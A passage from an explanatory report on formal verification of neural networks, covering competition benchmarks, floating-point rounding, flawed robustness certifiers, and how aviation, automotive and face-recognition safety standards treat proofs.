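The people who propose benchmarks choose the cases, so these shares are not success rates for networks in general. For some image benchmarks, they removed cases that a simple method could already prove. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the cases in the hardest new set, which contains small photographs and networks trained to be robust. Many of those cases were picked because α,β-CROWN had taken minutes on them or timed out.

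### What kinds of property do the benchmarks contain?

At least 11 of the 24 main benchmarks require a classifier or detector to give the right answer throughout a region around one input. The largest of these uses text rather than images, and has 1,080 cases in which a small network must recognise a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, even when the wording changes.

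Others resemble the ACAS Xu properties, which limit an output for a given range of inputs. For example, the benchmark with generated images requires that when a generative network produces a picture of a car at a specified distance, a second network estimates roughly that distance from the picture. A few concern control, including cersyve, in which the network combines the controller and the laws of motion. The verifier must show, for every state within set limits, that a vehicle or machine in a region marked safe stays in it. α,β-CROWN and two other tools settled all 12 cases, but the systems have only two to six state variables.

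The new format added two benchmarks that involve more than one run of an ACAS Xu network. One compares pairs of networks with the same structure, and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four. The other tests monotonicity. All 50 of its properties are false, and four tools refuted all of them, which shows that comparing two runs is now practical for networks of this size. This result doesn't necessarily mean the networks are faulty, because good advice doesn't have to change steadily in one direction as an intruder gets closer or faster.

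None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe compares faces or contains a traffic rule.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. But a chip rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two devices that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input.

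*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. A proof that SoftSign is monotone in exact arithmetic therefore does not hold for the program. The difference is tiny, but according to the paper, such errors add up over a network and can invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

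The competition probably contains a case of this. On its new adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and found the other 16 false, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 false. At least one property therefore received both a proof and a counterexample. The judges penalised no tool, because under their rules a counterexample whose output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a tool that claims a proof.

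Tools built for ordinary software could avoid the problem by verifying the code that actually runs. The paper on floating-point verification tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, the wrong one for 3%, and no answer for the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the missing code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

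Smaller number formats make the gap wider. They save memory and power, which matters in phones and vehicles, and some chips now calculate with 16 or even 8 bits. In property 3, distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet become network inputs between −0.3035 and −0.2986. The 16-bit format BFloat16 has only three numbers in that range, and the more precise of the two common 8-bit formats has none. That 8-bit format would round all these distances to −0.3125, which represents about 960 feet, so the network would never receive an input that the proof covers. Nobody has proposed running ACAS Xu in 8 bits. The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 let a writer specify which arithmetic the proof must cover, but the verifier still has to follow that specification.

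### When the certifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Leino and colleagues wrote software for their globally robust networks that bounds how fast the scores can change as the input changes, and certifies an answer if its score has a large enough lead over the others. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three ways to make this software certify answers that are not robust.

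Halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves a ReLU network's output essentially the same. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary digit classifier that had not been trained to be robust. Because of a bug that appears with small weights, the certification software calculated far too low a limit on how fast the scores could change, so it reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who checked it with this software would believe it was robust.

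The software also certified, at every radius, any output whose scores were all equal, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output. The third fault was that rounding turned the calculated limit into zero for networks with very small weights.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. It computes the limits once for each network and then certifies each answer by comparing scores. But the proof is also based on the network computing exactly, so rounding in the network that actually runs is still a problem.

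This has been done for few verifiers. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong, though 955 of these answers came from a single new tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. The winner gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

A false proof is also hard to notice, because the judges can reject it only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases of a benchmark with vision transformers (a newer type of image network), while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these cases, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of this one had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can check.

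### Which limits matter for drones, cars and phones?

Tools can check single advisories of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for drones in seconds, and they can now compare two runs as well, so network size is not the main obstacle. However, the format handles whole flights poorly. With one copy of the network for each second, a minute of flight would take 60 copies with 300 ReLUs each, plus the laws of motion between them. Checking the closed loop, in which the network and the drone's motion affect each other, therefore still needs specialised tools.

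For cars, whether a tool can check a property depends more on how many inputs can vary than on how many parameters the network has. The generated-image benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 cases because only five input values vary. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The object detector in the competition takes 8,112 input values, while a two-megapixel colour camera produces about six million.

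Memory is also a constraint, because the usual methods must fit the weights and their calculations on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports two ways of using two processors instead. Splitting the calculation halves the memory needed, but the bounds become much too loose in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights cuts peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds. With the second method, the researchers completed a proof for an image classifier with about 20 layers. But when a verifier splits a proof into cases, the values it keeps for each neuron take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights does not solve the problem.

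A phone's face-recognition network has both difficulties. Its input often has 37,632 values, three times as many as the largest traffic-sign images in the competition. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows multiplication, so it can at least express the property that no small change to an impostor's image brings its embedding within the threshold distance of the user's. But the phone probably runs the network in a low-precision number format, so a proof for exact arithmetic would not cover an impostor whose distance is only just above the threshold.

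## What do safety standards and regulators ask for?

The main safety rules for aircraft, cars and face authentication mostly call for makers to state the conditions in which a system will work, show that it was tested in those conditions, and keep its failures to an acceptable level. They do not require proof of a formal property of a neural network. A proof can provide some of the evidence, though, and European aviation guidance gives it the clearest role.

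### Why nobody can trace a weight to a requirement

For ordinary airborne software, US and European authorities accept the same standard, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. For critical software, developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. For example, if the requirement is "sound a warning if the landing gear is up below 500 feet", a reviewer can find the line with those two conditions and check the number. Developers must justify or remove any line that no requirement explains. They must also show that their tests run all of the code, because an untested line may do something the requirements don't call for.

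Formal proofs are welcome in this system. Since 2011 a supplement, DO-333, has let developers use them in place of some tests.

Traceability does not work for a trained network. The code is a short routine that multiplies, adds and applies ReLUs, and nearly the same routine could run a collision-avoidance network or a face authentication network. The behaviour depends on the weights, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) calls traceability irrelevant for neural networks because neither weights nor single lines of code represent design choices.

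Test coverage loses its meaning too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that one test can reach 100%. The small network from the beginning illustrates this:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The input (0.3, 0.2) runs every line of code. It also takes both branches of the ReLU routine, because one unit is on and the other is off. The output is 0.1, so a test of the property y ≤ 0.9 passes with full coverage, although the property is false at (1, 0).

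Reviewers also used tracing to catch behaviour that nobody had asked for. Cofer, who works for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, treats the loss of this check as the central problem, since a company then needs another way to show that training added nothing unintended.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks for *learning assurance*, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. A company applying for approval must define the operational design domain, collect data that represent it, and test the network on data not used in training. It must also estimate how much worse the network could perform on new inputs.

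EASA's concept paper of March 2024 breaks this into numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet each one. Formal methods appear under two of them:

- *Robustness in adverse conditions.* The paper calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations" at present. It suggests using them to find adversarial inputs, which the company can then add to the training data.
- *Keeping properties intact during conversion.* A network trained on a large computer may fly on a small chip with coarser numbers. The company must list the properties that should survive the change and verify that they did. EASA expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary here and gives formal methods as the example.

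The stronger expectation is therefore that two versions of a network share certain properties. A network can keep all of these properties on the new chip and still be unsafe if they were poorly chosen.

In another objective, EASA asks for stability under sensor noise across the whole operational design domain. No network that chooses between advisories could meet this literally, since its advice has to switch somewhere. But EASA asks for a set of verification cases that includes edge cases, which a company can supply without claiming that the advice never changes.

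None of this is binding law yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first half of a two-stage proposal. EASA (2026) also opened a new version of the concept paper for comment until August, extending it to cover reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA concedes that breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for ordinary software, may never fully describe what a learned system does.

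### The bearing study

In April 2023, EASA and Collins published ForMuLA, a joint study that tested the role of formal methods. Their example network estimates the remaining working life of a mechanical bearing so that ground crews can plan maintenance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods, supported by statistics, gave "concrete evidence" about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The tools must scale better before they suit larger networks, according to the report.

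A companion paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023), expresses the requirements as properties. Stability means that a small change in the input changes the estimate only a little. Monotonicity concerns sensor readings that move steadily in one direction, as they might when a bearing wears out. The requirements were meant to hold for all inputs, but the researchers verified them only around the points of the test dataset. They left for later work the question of how well these local properties represent the global ones.

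The proofs therefore support the claim that the estimate behaves sensibly near these recorded cases, but not the stronger claim that it does so for every bearing. EASA's concept paper describes this limit.

Three networks from this application are still in the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe monotonic shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point, and "if-then" properties, which have the same form as the ACAS Xu properties and require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs do. Estimating a bearing's remaining life is easier than advising on an intruder aircraft, though, because remaining life can shrink gradually, while an advisory has to jump from "left" to "right".

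Cofer also reports on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Verification showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it revealed cases where the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer lists this as unintended behaviour, a kind of fault that can no longer be found by tracing.

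### How critical may a network be?

Aviation ranks software by the effect a failure could have, from level A, where it could bring down the aircraft, to level D, where the effect would be minor, and level E, where it would not affect safety. The European regulator, EASA, will not initially accept neural networks at levels A or B. Its American counterpart, the FAA, also wants to start with less critical uses.

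A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing ED-324 / ARP6983, the standard that both regulators may eventually accept. The first issue will stop at level C and cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and never change in service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation on the draft, calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is a statistical target rather than a property that must hold for all inputs. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication has slipped from June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December.

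The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, its 2024 roadmap keeps existing rules wherever they work and begins with networks that stay fixed after training. An early project, at design assurance level D, was a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the operational design domain, the data and the training, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance. The published list of evidence does not include formal proof.

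The FAA also worries that the joint standard puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants requirements on characteristics such as expected error, confidence and *sensitivity*, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A verifier can bound sensitivity, but calculating expected error requires data or an assumed distribution because it depends on how often each input occurs.

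In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues try another approach, with a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway as the example. They build on the *Overarching Properties*, three broad claims that a developer must argue for:

- Intent: the stated behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system does what was stated.
- Innocuity: anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm.

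Despite their name, the Overarching Properties are not properties a verifier could check. A proof mainly supports correctness, which means that the system meets its stated requirements. The problem with property 2 of ACAS Xu was with intent, which means that the stated requirements are the right ones, because the networks violated a requirement that their designers, on reflection, did not want.

Cofer would allow simple networks in much more critical uses than regulators now do. A network with a few sensor inputs of known range could qualify even for level A if the company justifies the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that process images would not qualify. This distinction seems sensible, and ACAS Xu's networks are of the simple kind. But its prototype networks could still steer a drone into a collision despite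 having many proved properties, so at level A the justification ought to cover the closed loop.

### Cars: faults, shortcomings and data

Three international standards divide the problem for road vehicles. Carmakers apply them and write the detailed safety requirements themselves.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers list the hazards and rate each by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control it. They then set safety goals, for example that the car must not brake hard without reason on a motorway. The standard recommends, but does not require, formal verification of software units at its two highest levels of risk.

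A neural network that processes camera images can miss a pedestrian even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such shortcomings, along with foreseeable misuse. Under the standard, engineers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and work to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios. Formal properties help least with the unknown ones, because someone has to think of a scenario before writing a precondition for it. A broad precondition can include some unknown hazardous scenarios by accident, if the model behind it can represent them.

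ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It sets requirements for datasets and for a reasoned argument that the AI component is safe enough. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists ISO 22440, a broader standard on AI and functional safety, as still in draft.

### "A competent and careful human driver"

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two texts, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. The draft adopted in January, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, requires the system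 to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform

"at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words, "careful and competent human drivers".

To check this with a program, one must first decide what it compares. It could compare single situations:

for every situation s, if a competent and careful driver would avoid a collision in s, then the car avoids one in s

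Or it could compare averages:

collisions per kilometre of the car ≤ collisions per kilometre of competent and careful drivers

Suppose such drivers would have 100 serious collisions over some distance and the car has 20, but any careful driver would have avoided five of those 20. The car easily passes the comparison of averages, but those five collisions make it fail the comparison of situations. Regulators would probably welcome the car, while the families of the five victims might not. The same conflict arose over the ACAS Xu tail chase.

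Both versions also need a model of the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, supplies a formula for one manoeuvre. If a slower vehicle cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

v / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 metres per second this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A verifier could use the formula as it stands.

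The formula describes a competent driver, who reacts quickly and brakes hard, but not necessarily a careful one. A careful driver would often have eased off earlier, on seeing that the other lane was ending. On an icy road, where nobody can brake at 6 m/s², a careful driver would have slowed down long before anyone cut in. The formula also does not cover a mattress that falls off a lorry, whereas a court can ask what a careful driver would have done. For situations it does not specify, Regulation No. 157 itself uses the general standard of a "competent and careful human driver".

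Traffic recordings alone cannot fill the gap. Most of the drivers that Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked on German motorways broke at least one rule, so a model of the average driver would represent someone rather careless. Somebody has to choose which drivers count as careful, and that choice largely determines the result. The summary in UN News (2026) refers only to a "competent human driver", a description that also fits many skilled drivers who follow other vehicles too closely.

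### The safety case

The UN rules do not settle these questions in advance. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must present a *safety case* and have its safety management audited. The system may not rely on learning that changes it while it drives. According to UN News, manufacturers must also use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system is soundly designed and follows traffic rules.

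A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An invented one for automatic braking might claim that, in daylight and at up to 15 metres per second, the car hits fewer pedestrians than a set target. Three further claims could support it:

1. If the network reports a pedestrian at least 27 metres ahead, the car stops in time.
2. The network reports 99.99% of pedestrians by that distance.
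3. The pedestrians in the test data resemble those the car will meet.

Engineers could prove the first claim from the laws of motion if they assume a response time and a braking rate. Each assumption is then another claim that needs evidence, such as brake tests on worn tyres. The second claim needs measurement, and the third needs judgement about the data. In making that judgement, engineers could leave out the case of a person lying in the road without noticing.

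A proof may count as evidence under the UN rules, but only for the part of the argument it covers. Because the rules are flexible, a well-written safety case can persuade an assessor even when an important claim is missing.

### Faces: verification and identification

The EU AI Act regulates face recognition by its use. *Verification* compares a person with one stored identity, as in unlocking a phone. *Remote identification* searches a database for whoever is on camera, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes remote identification and, as Addleshaw Goddard note, sorting people by sensitive characteristics. The list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

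The same network can therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules on a phone but subject to them at a railway station, where it searches the crowd for faces on a list. One reason to treat the two uses differently is that a search through a large database has far more chances to produce a false match than a single comparison. The main reason for the legal distinction, though, is that even a perfectly accurate system could track people without their knowledge.

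The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data and an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but the Act sets no figure for it and does not require proofs. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that a May 2026 agreement in principle would postpone these duties for biometric systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

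NIST and certification schemes such as FIDO's set exact limits for face verification. Because FIDO's laboratories test the finished product, they do not need to trace code or inspect weights. A proof that small pixel changes cannot turn an impostor into a match would help a designer, but it could not replace these tests, because it does not show how often the network wrongly matches two real people.

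### The three sectors compared

| | Aircraft | Road vehicles | Face verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed requirements | The company seeking approval, under the regulator's objectives | The manufacturer, under ISO standards and UN or national rules | NIST or the certification scheme |
| What they must specify | Function, operational design domain, data, performance | Operational design domain, hazards, safety goals | Error rates and kinds of attack |
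| Main evidence | Data analysis and tests | Safety case, simulation, track and road trials | Tests with people and fakes |
| Role of a formal proof | EASA names it as one way to meet some objectives | Can support a claim in the safety case | None in FIDO's error-rate tests |

Face verification has the most exact requirements of the three, although its errors are rarely fatal. One reason is that its error rates are easy to measure. A laboratory can get tens of thousands of comparisons from a few hundred volunteers, but it can't stage thousands of fatal crashes to measure how often a car causes one. Carmakers and aircraft makers have to argue for safety from indirect evidence, so a proof is most useful to them.
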